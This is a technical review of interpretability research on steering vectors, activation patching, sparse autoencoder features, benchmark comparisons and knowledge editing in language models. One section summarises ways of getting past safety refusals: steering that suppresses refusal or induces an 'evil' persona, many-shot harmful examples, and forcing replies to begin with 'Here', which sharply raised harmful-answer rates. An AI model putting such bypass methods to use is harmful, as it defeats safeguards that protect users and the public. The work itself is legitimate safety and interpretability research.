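Adding any multiple of v₀ to a steering vector v leaves its effect unchanged, to a first approximation. Infinitely many vectors therefore have about the same effect, and we can't tell from the output which of them, if any, the network uses to represent the property. Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when the observations can't determine it.

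In the worked linear example, the output was the second coordinate of the activation. The vectors (0.6, 0.8), (0, 0.8) and (−3, 0.8) all raise it by 0.8, although only (0.6, 0.8) is the encoding vector of f2. A researcher who also measured the first coordinate as an output could tell the three vectors apart, because they change it by 0.6, 0 and −3. How much a researcher can identify by steering therefore depends on how many outputs they measure.

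A language model computes tens of thousands of token scores from an activation of only a few thousand numbers. Adding a vector v₀ to the activation at the final step leaves every token probability unchanged only if v₀ has the same inner product with every unembedding vector, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output. No nonzero vector meets this condition if the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors has an inverse. Park and colleagues used that inverse to compute their steering vectors for LLaMA-2, so in that model every change to the normalised final activation alters some probability. Lengthening the activation before normalisation has little effect, because normalisation removes most of the change. But the direction that lengthens an activation differs between inputs, so a fixed steering vector can't match it for all of them.

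An exact null direction would also be surprising in earlier layers. The residual stream is additive, so nothing forces the network to discard a dimension completely. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that J can have full rank, and rely instead on the idea that many directions have very little effect. This weaker claim fits Shafran and Geva's finding that the output is sensitive to few directions. But those directions change with the context, so a direction with little effect on one prompt may matter on another.

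Venkatesh and Kurapath tried to estimate how many directions are inactive, but they measured how activations vary between prompts instead of how the output responds. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. However, they used 200 prompts, and with one activation per prompt, activations can vary in at most 199 dimensions. A direction in which activations don't vary may also have a large effect on the output, like the third coordinate of the linear example.

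Their main experiment used Llama and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with steering vectors computed as differences of averages for five traits, including formality and truthfulness. They added a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector and used classifiers to score the resulting text for the trait. With ten random vectors per trait, the scores shifted by an average of 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations. Researchers conventionally call shifts below 0.2 negligible.

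However, the random vectors had length one, which may have been very short compared with the steering vectors. Nadaf's function vectors for the same Llama model had an average length of about 16. Adding a perpendicular vector of length one to a vector that long turns it by 3.5 degrees.

A second test added perpendicular vectors of the same length as the steering vector and directly measured the change in token scores. Each vector moved the scores 0.54 to 1.05 times as far as the steering vector did, so these directions are active.

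Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion, because replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more. But a replacement makes two changes, removing one vector and adding another. If the two changes have equally large and unrelated effects, the ratio of one effect to the combined effect should be 1/√2, or about 0.71. For Qwen, the five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. For Llama, where the steering vectors had larger effects than the perpendicular ones, the ratios were lower, as expected from the same reasoning.

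They also compared difference-of-averages vectors with vectors along the direction of greatest variance. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine between the two was −0.54, yet the classifier scores for the steered texts differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. They regard this as the most striking sign of equivalence. The small difference could equally mean that neither vector changed sentiment much, since they give no score for unsteered text in this comparison.

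Many different vectors can produce similar formality scores while changing the model's predictions in other ways. This is a reason to doubt that a vector represents formality just because it makes text more formal. The doubt comes from measuring only one trait, so measuring the vector's other effects as well would reduce it.

### Whether a prompt could produce the steered state

A steering vector may also work by putting the network in a state that no prompt can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always does this. The function from prompts to activations would be *surjective* if every possible activation had a prompt that produced it.

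Their argument begins with counting. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they produce finitely many activations, scattered in a continuous space. A point displaced by some vector will almost never land exactly on another of them. The theorems make this precise for three kinds of steering vector:

- For a random vector, the probability that a steered activation equals the natural activation of any prompt is zero.
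- The same holds for a difference of averages, provided each average covers at least two prompts.
- A vector chosen to force a match at one token will almost surely fail to match at the next.

The condition on averages is needed because, with one prompt on each side, the vector is h₁ − h₂, and adding it to h₂ gives exactly h₁.

The proofs require real-analytic activation functions, which are a type of smooth function, and weights that were randomly initialized and trained for finitely many steps. They also assume exact arithmetic. Real models round their numbers, so their activations come from a finite set and a match is no longer strictly impossible. Mishra and colleagues' theorems don't cover rounding, but their experiments gave similar results in a model with weights rounded to four bits.

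Requiring a steered activation to exactly equal one that a prompt produces is a demanding standard. If prompts produced only the activations 1, 2 and 3, a steered activation of 2.0000001 would match none of them, but hardly any network would behave differently there than at 2. By the same standard, most points on the fitted curves that Wurgaft and colleagues used for steering are unreachable by prompts. For interpretability, it matters more whether some prompt comes close enough to produce the same computation, and Mishra and colleagues leave closeness to future work.

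Their experiments bear on this indirectly. They steered three models of up to about a billion parameters with a vector that suppresses refusal and one for an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They ran SipIt, an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from its activations by trying every token at each position. It recovered all the original prompts from natural activations but found no match for steered activations, even at the first token. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as if unsteered.

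SipIt only searches prompts of the original length, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of harmful answers before the question. With 32 or more, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model often stopped refusing, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering work by different internal mechanisms, and that Bigelow and colleagues' account, in which both shift the same belief, doesn't hold at the level of activations.

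That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. A long context changes an activation in many ways, and the total distance includes all of them. The examples could have moved the activation in the same direction as the steering vector while moving it further in other directions. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts only the log-odds of a behaviour, so it could be right even if the activations differ.

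A separate experiment gives better evidence that steering can do what a given prompt can't. Mishra and colleagues made models begin their replies with the word "Here", which often makes them comply with harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, this raised the rate of harmful answers from 4 to 93 percent, compared with 99 percent for steering. In a version of the model trained to withstand disturbed activations, the forced word produced no harmful answers, while steering still produced them 91 percent of the time. Some other prompt might succeed where this one failed, but steering a model into a behaviour doesn't establish that users could get the same behaviour with a prompt.

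### The subspace patching illusion

Activation patching avoids inserting unnatural activations only when a researcher copies the whole activation. Copying one component mixes two activations, and *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the mixture can produce an effect that neither input would.

The effect arises from a direction with two parts. One part is *disconnected*, meaning that it varies between inputs but nothing later in the network depends on it. The other is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but hardly varies between inputs. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the output equals the second. Input A produces (1, 0) and input B produces (−1, 0), so the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. The direction v = (1, 1)/√2 combines the two equally. The table shows the effect of copying different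 parts of B's activation into the run on A.

| Part copied from B | Activation after patching | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along v | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |

For the fourth row, subtracting A's activation from B's gives (−2, 0). The component of this difference along v is (−1, −1), and adding it to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The difference between the inputs lies entirely in the first coordinate, but projecting it onto v transfers half of it to the second. The output doesn't depend on the variable that distinguishes A from B, but a researcher who saw the output change might conclude that v holds this variable and that the variable controls the output.

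For a direction at an angle θ from the first coordinate, the patch changes the second coordinate by −2·cos θ·sin θ, or −sin 2θ. The change is largest at 45 degrees, where the two coordinates have equal weight. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, equal weights are also optimal in the general case. This is a particular problem for methods that search for the direction with the largest patching effect, because they may favour such a combination.

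*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports a case in a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Patching one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 percent, while patching the block's whole output increased it by 8 percent.

Comparing a partial patch with a full one is therefore a useful but inconclusive check. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues had validated as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place.

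Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. A rotated version of the example shows one way this could be true. Let the activation be (x, −x), and let the output be the sum of the two coordinates, which is zero for every x. Copying only the first coordinate from a run with x = −1 into a run with x = 1 gives (−1, −1) and an output of −2, while copying the whole activation leaves the output at zero. The first coordinate is again an equal mixture of a disconnected direction, (1, −1), and a dormant one, (1, 1). Yet it may belong to a component that affects the output, while another component cancels that effect. The algebra is the same in both examples, so whether the effect is an illusion depends on whether the coordinates correspond to working parts of the network.

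Grant and colleagues study the wider problem of interventions that push activations away from those a network naturally produces. They call the resulting activations *divergent representations*. Some divergences are harmless because they lie in directions that the behaviour doesn't depend on. Others are pernicious because they activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't. In the first example, any change to the first coordinate is harmless, and any change to the second is pernicious.

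The size of an intervention doesn't distinguish the two. The patched activation (0, −1) is as long as the natural activations, and the change that produced it was shorter than the distance between the natural ones. It differs from them in its second coordinate, which is zero for every natural input. A researcher could look for such differences by comparing patched activations with the spread of natural ones in each direction, but for an activation of 4,096 numbers, this requires natural activations from thousands of inputs.

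## Sparse autoencoder features as explanations and as controls

A researcher building a probe or a steering vector first chooses a property and then looks for a direction that fits it. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers then work out what each one means. Each direction comes with a rule for when it is active and a vector to add to the activations, so SAEs looked like a single tool for both explaining and controlling a model.

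### Encoder and decoder

An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its *encoder* turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers a, and its *decoder* turns that list back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. Training chooses the matrices W and the offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (penalty on a)

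The first term favours accurate reconstruction. The penalty favours lists with few active entries, and λ sets the balance between the two. The penalty can be the sum of the entries of a or the number of nonzero entries. For Gemma 2-2B, the list commonly has about 16,000 entries, roughly seven times the length of an activation. The list is longer because a model may represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, with only a few of them relevant to any one token.

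Each entry in the list is an *SAE feature* with two vectors. Its row of W_enc determines when the feature is active. Its column of W_dec is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction, and also the vector researchers add when they steer. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, and cites Haufe and colleagues' work on filters as a reason not to use the encoder's vectors as representations of concepts.

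In the worked linear example, if f1 and f2 are never negative, an ideal SAE would have the decoder columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are the encoding vectors, and the encoder rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which read each property without interference from the other. An SAE can therefore represent both a read direction and an encoding direction for each property. But its loss does not include the model's output, so training does not favour features that affect behaviour.

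To steer with feature i, Jørgensen and Hansen set its activation to a chosen value α and decode the edited list. They then add back x − x̂, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

x_new = x + (α − a_i) d_i

where d_i is the feature's decoder column. This is ordinary steering along d_i, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already was. Without the correction for reconstruction error, passing an activation through the SAE changes it even before any steering.

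### What a label describes

Researchers usually label features automatically, by showing a language model texts that activate a feature and asking it to describe what they have in common. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) graded each description by having the same model use it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. Both steps depend only on the encoder, so a label can get a perfect grade and still poorly describe how the decoder column affects the output.

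*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that is strongly active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately while the model continued "She saw a" produced a sentence about a teacher, and amplifying it strongly produced the word "school" over and over. The model was continuing as if the previous word had been "primary". This effect makes sense given that the model predicts the next word, but a label that mentions only "primary", though right about the input, would not lead anyone to expect text about schools.

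A feature's label can also misdescribe the input it responds to. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, a 2024 comparison of four interpretability methods, found that a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes encoded "beans" and "coffee beans", so amplifying it only sometimes made the model mention coffee.

### Intervention as a common test

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* proposed testing an explanation by acting on it. If a feature means "coffee", raising it should make the model write about coffee. To compare methods on equal terms, the paper put probes, SAEs, the logit lens and the tuned lens into the same form. Each method encodes an activation into features, edits one feature, and decodes the result back into an activation. For the logit lens, the features are token scores, and an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix converts the edited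 scores back into an activation.

One study tried steering four models toward ten simple topics, including coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts. It measured how often the topic appeared in the text and how large a change to the activation this required. One steered completion began, "The coolest wildlife I've ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree". Probes and SAEs both needed much larger changes than the two lenses to bring up the topic, even though the probes classified every training and test example correctly.

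The logit lens succeeded about 50 percent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 percent, with the text staying close to its normal coherence. However, the test favored these methods because it counted an intervention as successful when a particular word or phrase appeared, and the lenses directly edit the scores of tokens. They lose this advantage for concepts without a matching token. For example, the researchers couldn't use the logit lens at all to make a model write in French.

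They also found that the changes made with SAEs were nearly perpendicular to those made with the lenses, even for topics where both worked. They suggest that SAEs and probes tend to represent tokens the model has already seen, while the lenses represent the token it is about to write.

### AxBench

Ten topics are too few to rank methods with confidence. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, and scored detection and steering separately. The concepts came from the labels of public SAE features, and a language model wrote examples expressing each one. The detection test also included difficult negative examples, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

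In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions during the intervention. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that repeats the concept endlessly scores zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and computed the score on the other half.

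| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

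In the detection column, prompting means having a language model read the text and rate whether the concept is present, without looking at activations. In the steering column, it means instructing the model to include the concept.

Wu and colleagues found that, on average over hundreds of concepts, the linear probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the difference of means steers more than twice as well. Marks and Tegmark had reported the same pattern for truth in one model. Wu and colleagues gave both vectors length one and then tuned the strength for each concept, so vector length is unlikely to explain the difference in steering. Across the nine methods scored on both tasks, the rank correlation between detection and steering is only 0.33.

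The two SAE rows differ only in how the feature was chosen. When Wu and colleagues replaced the feature labelled with the concept with the one that best detected it in labelled examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the supervised methods had 144 examples of each concept, while an SAE needs none. But the concepts were the SAE features' own labels, which should have favoured SAEs. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels partly explain the SAEs' bad result, since automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract patterns.

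ReFT-r1 is the most relevant evidence on whether one vector can both detect a concept and steer a model toward it. Wu and colleagues trained its vector to classify examples and to make the desired text more likely when added to the activations. It detected concepts about as well as the best methods and steered much better than any other fixed vector, so a vector good at both tasks often exists. But because the vector was trained for both tasks, this result doesn't show that the model itself uses it to represent the concept.

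### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues argue that SAEs did badly on AxBench because many of the chosen features were unsuited to steering. They define two scores, both based on a list L of the 20 tokens whose unembedding vectors rank highest when compared with the feature's decoder column.

The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in L. For the "primary" feature, it is 0.82.

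The *output score* measures what happens when the feature is amplified on the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Let p be the probability of the highest-ranked token from L, r its rank among all tokens, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The score is the increase in

(1 − r/|V|) · p

caused by the amplification. For the "primary" feature it is 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 whose list consists of forms of "hair" has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Amplifying it gave a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

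Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and many features in the layers between scored low on both. The few features that scored high on both had odd effects when used for steering. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

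Part of this separation comes from the definitions. A feature gets a high input score if it is active on the words it promotes, but text rarely repeats a word immediately. A feature that helps the model predict "hair" would normally be active just before that word, perhaps on "her" or "curly". It could respond to a clear kind of input and still have an input score of zero. The scores therefore show that features rarely respond to the words they promote, not that features useful for control lack a readable meaning.

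To test selection, Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores and repeated the AxBench steering test in Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

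The paper's headline gain of two to three times compares the selected features with the published SAE scores. Relative to the paper's own rerun, selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. In layer 31, repeating the experiment changed the score about three times as much as selection did. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain the change between runs. Because each concept has one feature, removing a feature also removes its concept from the test, whereas the other methods' scores are averages over all the concepts.

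### Whether selection rescues SAEs

The result partly supports using SAEs for steering. Some decoder columns are good controls, and running the model once per feature helps to find them. But the result does less to explain why SAEs should be good at steering, because the output score ignores the texts on which a feature is active. If researchers have to measure a feature's effect before they can trust it as a control, interpreting the feature from those texts hasn't told them much about control.

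Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They ranked the SAEs by how well feature labels predicted activation and by how well the features steered the model. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a random pair also steers better about 65 percent of the time. The agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54, and disappeared among those with hundreds of active features per token.

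Wang and colleagues also proposed selecting features by how much amplifying each one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, regardless of which tokens they are. This measure resembles the capacity in Shafran and Geva's formula. They report that selecting features this way improved steering by 52.5 percent over the output score, and that the correlation across SAEs between interpretability and steering fell to about zero when the selected features were used. Selection itself may have weakened the correlation, since taking the best features from each SAE can make the SAEs more alike in how well they steer.

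Jørgensen and Hansen reached a more favourable conclusion by improving the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They treated each feature as a probe that predicts a tag when the feature is active on enough of a post's tokens, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches. They then ran the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B.

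At several of the sites, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen had also filtered features by output score, but skipping that step made only a modest difference, so features chosen only for what they detect could still control the output.

These results are not directly comparable with AxBench's, because tags such as "baseball" are simpler concepts than many automatic labels, and prompting also did better on them. But with tags, the judge rated features almost as high as prompts for including the concept, which it had not done with the automatic labels. The features that matched tags also steered better than random features when the researchers kept the automatic labels for both. These findings suggest that bad labels and poorly chosen features caused some of the apparent gap between reading and control, at least for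 clear topics.

A concept may also need more than one feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) steers with sets of features whose average activations differ between two groups of examples. Multiplying every feature's decoder column by that difference and summing the results gives the difference-of-means vector, apart from reconstruction error, so selecting features is a way to filter that vector.

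Filtering often helped. For sentiment in Llama 2 7B, the difference of means succeeded 45 percent of the time and a probe 48 percent. Four ways of choosing features had success rates from 45 to 66 percent. But for making Gemma 2 2B choose between conflicting pieces of knowledge, the difference of means did slightly better, at 60 percent compared with 58 to 60. When Liu and colleagues replaced half of the 100 highest-scoring features with others chosen at random from those ranked a little lower, some of the new sets steered better. They attribute this to *feature splitting*, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, some of which have low scores.

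### What feature steering costs

A steering test can miss damage to abilities it doesn't measure. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in *Mind the Performance Gap*. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a plain-language request, such as "be funny", and chooses SAE features and their values. They applied 14 such requests while two Llama models answered 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer on five-point scales for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

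| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 70B, no request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

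Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy on exam questions. Accuracy fell most for behaviours that seldom appear in answers to such questions. The smaller model got 32 percent of the questions right with the request to be humorous and 25 percent with the request to be educational and accessible. Guessing among four options would also be expected to get 25 percent. Some of the drop may not reflect lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model did not give it in the required format.

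In the table, prompting appears not to reduce accuracy, partly because it barely changed behaviour. In the larger model, it raised the behaviour score only from 3.09 to 3.11. Sprejer and colleagues tested the tool only at its default strength, so the results don't show whether a lower strength could have changed behaviour as much as prompting did without reducing accuracy.

In AxBench, stronger steering made models follow instructions less well, whether the steering vector came from an SAE or any other method tested. Researchers need to measure the intended and unintended effects over a range of strengths to tell whether a poor result comes from the method or from a badly chosen strength. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proposes a protocol of this kind, which also checks whether reversing an intervention reverses its effect and whether the intervention still works on new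 inputs.

### Curves in pieces

SAEs describe an activation as a sum of straight directions, which raises a problem if a concept lies along a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve or surface:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features serves as a set of coordinates for the whole shape.
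- **Shattering:** different features cover different parts of the shape, with almost no overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features cover overlapping parts, and no small group accounts for the whole.

In artificial data made from known shapes, having too few features active at once led to shattering, and having too many led to dilution. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many features each needed to reconstruct concepts such as years, colours and days. Adding features kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions that each shape occupies, which is a sign of dilution.

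For interpretability, this means that a feature's label may be correct but describe only part of a larger structure. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, describes a temperature curve with a feature labelled as cold weather at one end and a feature labelled as extreme heat at the other. Neither label shows that the model arranges temperatures along a scale. For years, some features track the last digit, so they are active once every ten years, while others track the decade. Bhalla and colleagues add that many ways to divide the same curve among features are equally good, which may be why SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

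Steering with a single SAE feature can also move an activation off the curve when that feature represents only one part of it. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has one feature for each day, with a decoder column pointing from the centre to that day. If we add Thursday's column to an activation for Monday, the result points midway between Tuesday and Wednesday and lies only 0.45 from the centre. If we add three times Thursday's column, the result points roughly towards Thursday but lies 2.1 from the centre, more than twice as far out as any of the days. To reach Thursday exactly, we have to add Thursday's column and subtract Monday's.

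Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is why steering with a single feature is often weak or brittle. They show that outputs change smoothly when they move activations between the averages for neighbouring values, but they don't compare this with single-feature steering, so their explanation is untested. It is also harder to apply to concepts with no obvious order, such as baseball or coffee, and SAEs have had trouble with those too.

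Whether splitting a curve is a mistake depends on how the model uses it. If the weekday ring is seven separate states, as Gupta and colleagues argue, one feature per day would describe it well, and the only error in the example would be leaving Monday's feature on. For years or temperatures, where the values in between are meaningful, the pieces need to be recombined.

Bhalla and colleagues group features whose activity depends on one another. They fit a statistical model that estimates whether activity in one feature makes activity in another more or less likely, after accounting for the remaining features. This method grouped the right features for colours, days and temperatures, while the cosine between decoder columns did not. Liu and colleagues use that cosine to find the pieces of a split concept, which may work for near-duplicates but would miss features on distant parts of a curve.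 The statistical method also found an unexpected group related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts at once make the statistical relationships less clear, and they call for methods that learn whole shapes from the start.

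## Where a fact is found and where it can be edited

Researchers also look for where a model holds knowledge, such as in a layer, an attention head or a set of weights. If reading and control share a structure, the place where a model stores a fact should be the best place to change it. Many methods for permanently editing a model's weights rest on this assumption.

### Tracing and rewriting one fact

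Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a form of activation patching that they called *causal tracing*. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle", they ran the model three times:

- **Clean run:** the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
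- **Corrupted run:** they add random noise to the input vectors for "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
- **Restored run:** they add the noise again, but put one saved activation back at its own layer and token.

An activation's effect is how much more likely "Seattle" is in the restored run than in the corrupted one. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one layer-15 activation at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

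They tested this with an editing method called ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. It treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward block as a memory. A *key* k identifies the subject, and the *value* v = Wk carries information about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Average the block's internal activation at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random prefixes. This gives the key k*.
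2. Search for a value v* that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the block's output at that token, but hardly changes what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k* into v* and disturbs other memories as little as possible:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from Wikipedia text, and Λ is a multiple of v* − Wk*, the difference between the new value and the old one.

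The edit therefore reads with one vector, C⁻¹k*, and writes with another, Λ. For any key k, the block adds Λ multiplied by the inner product of C⁻¹k* and k to its output. The reading vector is a filter in Haufe and colleagues' sense. Suppose k* = (1, 0) and C has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Then C⁻¹k* points along (1, −0.8), so the edit doesn't affect a subject with the key (0.8, 1). If the edit read with k* itself, that subject would receive 80 percent of the change.

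ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one in nearly all of 7,500 edits, and in 96 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer was still more probable than the new one 75 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent before editing. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name, and they carried over to rephrased prompts best at layer 18, close to where tracing had found the largest effect. This suggested using tracing to decide where to edit a fact, but ROME chooses v* by its effect on the output, so the method does not require the edited block to have stored "Seattle".

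### Whether tracing predicts where edits succeed

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit.

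For each fact, they edited nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 2 to 51 percent scores 0.5, because the increase is 49 of a possible 98 percentage points. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

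The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in ROME's scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. This can't be the whole reason, because tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points across all the editing methods and tasks that Hase and colleagues tried, even though layer choice explained only 58.5 percent of the variance on average.

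The tasks were meant to bring editing closer to tracing. This is what each required for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

| Task | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" likely |
| Tracing reversal | Make likely whatever the model answers when noise obscures the name |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely |
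| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even though noise obscures the name |

Fact forcing is the closest match to tracing, since it uses the same noisy input and raises the probability of the same answer. It also showed the strongest relationship between tracing and editing success. With fine-tuning restricted to one or five layers, tracing explained an extra 3 percent of the variance, compared with about 1.5 percent in other experiments. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose one. Tracing was also hardly any help with erasing facts, the task where knowing a fact's location might seem most useful.

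Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing measures where a fact's information passes through the network, which differs from where a change would best alter the answer, and that an edit to one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit can do this because each block adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose one block adds 3 to the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris", and the other blocks add nothing. Tracing would find that block. But an edit that makes another block subtract 6 would also change the answer to "Paris", while leaving the original 3 in place.

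Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store a given fact, citing evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model, so they would be surprised if the override hypothesis were true and leave it to future work. They credit tracing with identifying the right token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens.

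### Edits at random places

The converse question is whether a successful edit shows that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following the earlier method of inference-time intervention, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes and added a difference-of-averages vector to each. To measure the effect, they multiplied truthfulness by informativeness, so that the model could not score well by avoiding the question.

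The selected heads did much better than random sets of 16 (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), but this may not mean that truthfulness is located in them, because the same activations determined both the heads and the vectors. In heads where a probe is inaccurate, the difference of averages may be mostly noise, so the random heads may have done worse because of their vectors rather than their location.

To separate the two, Wang and Veitch looked for the best possible edit at each location. They trained the added vectors, and a rule for setting their strength from the current activation, to favour true answers over false ones. These edits worked about as well at the selected heads as fine-tuning across all the heads, and they often worked just as well at the random heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that matched full fine-tuning, none of which had high probe accuracy.

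The single-head result could explain why random sets of 16 worked. If about five in every 24 heads are enough on their own, a random set of 16 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. Location still matters somewhat, because most single heads did not do as well, but probe accuracy did not identify the ones that did.

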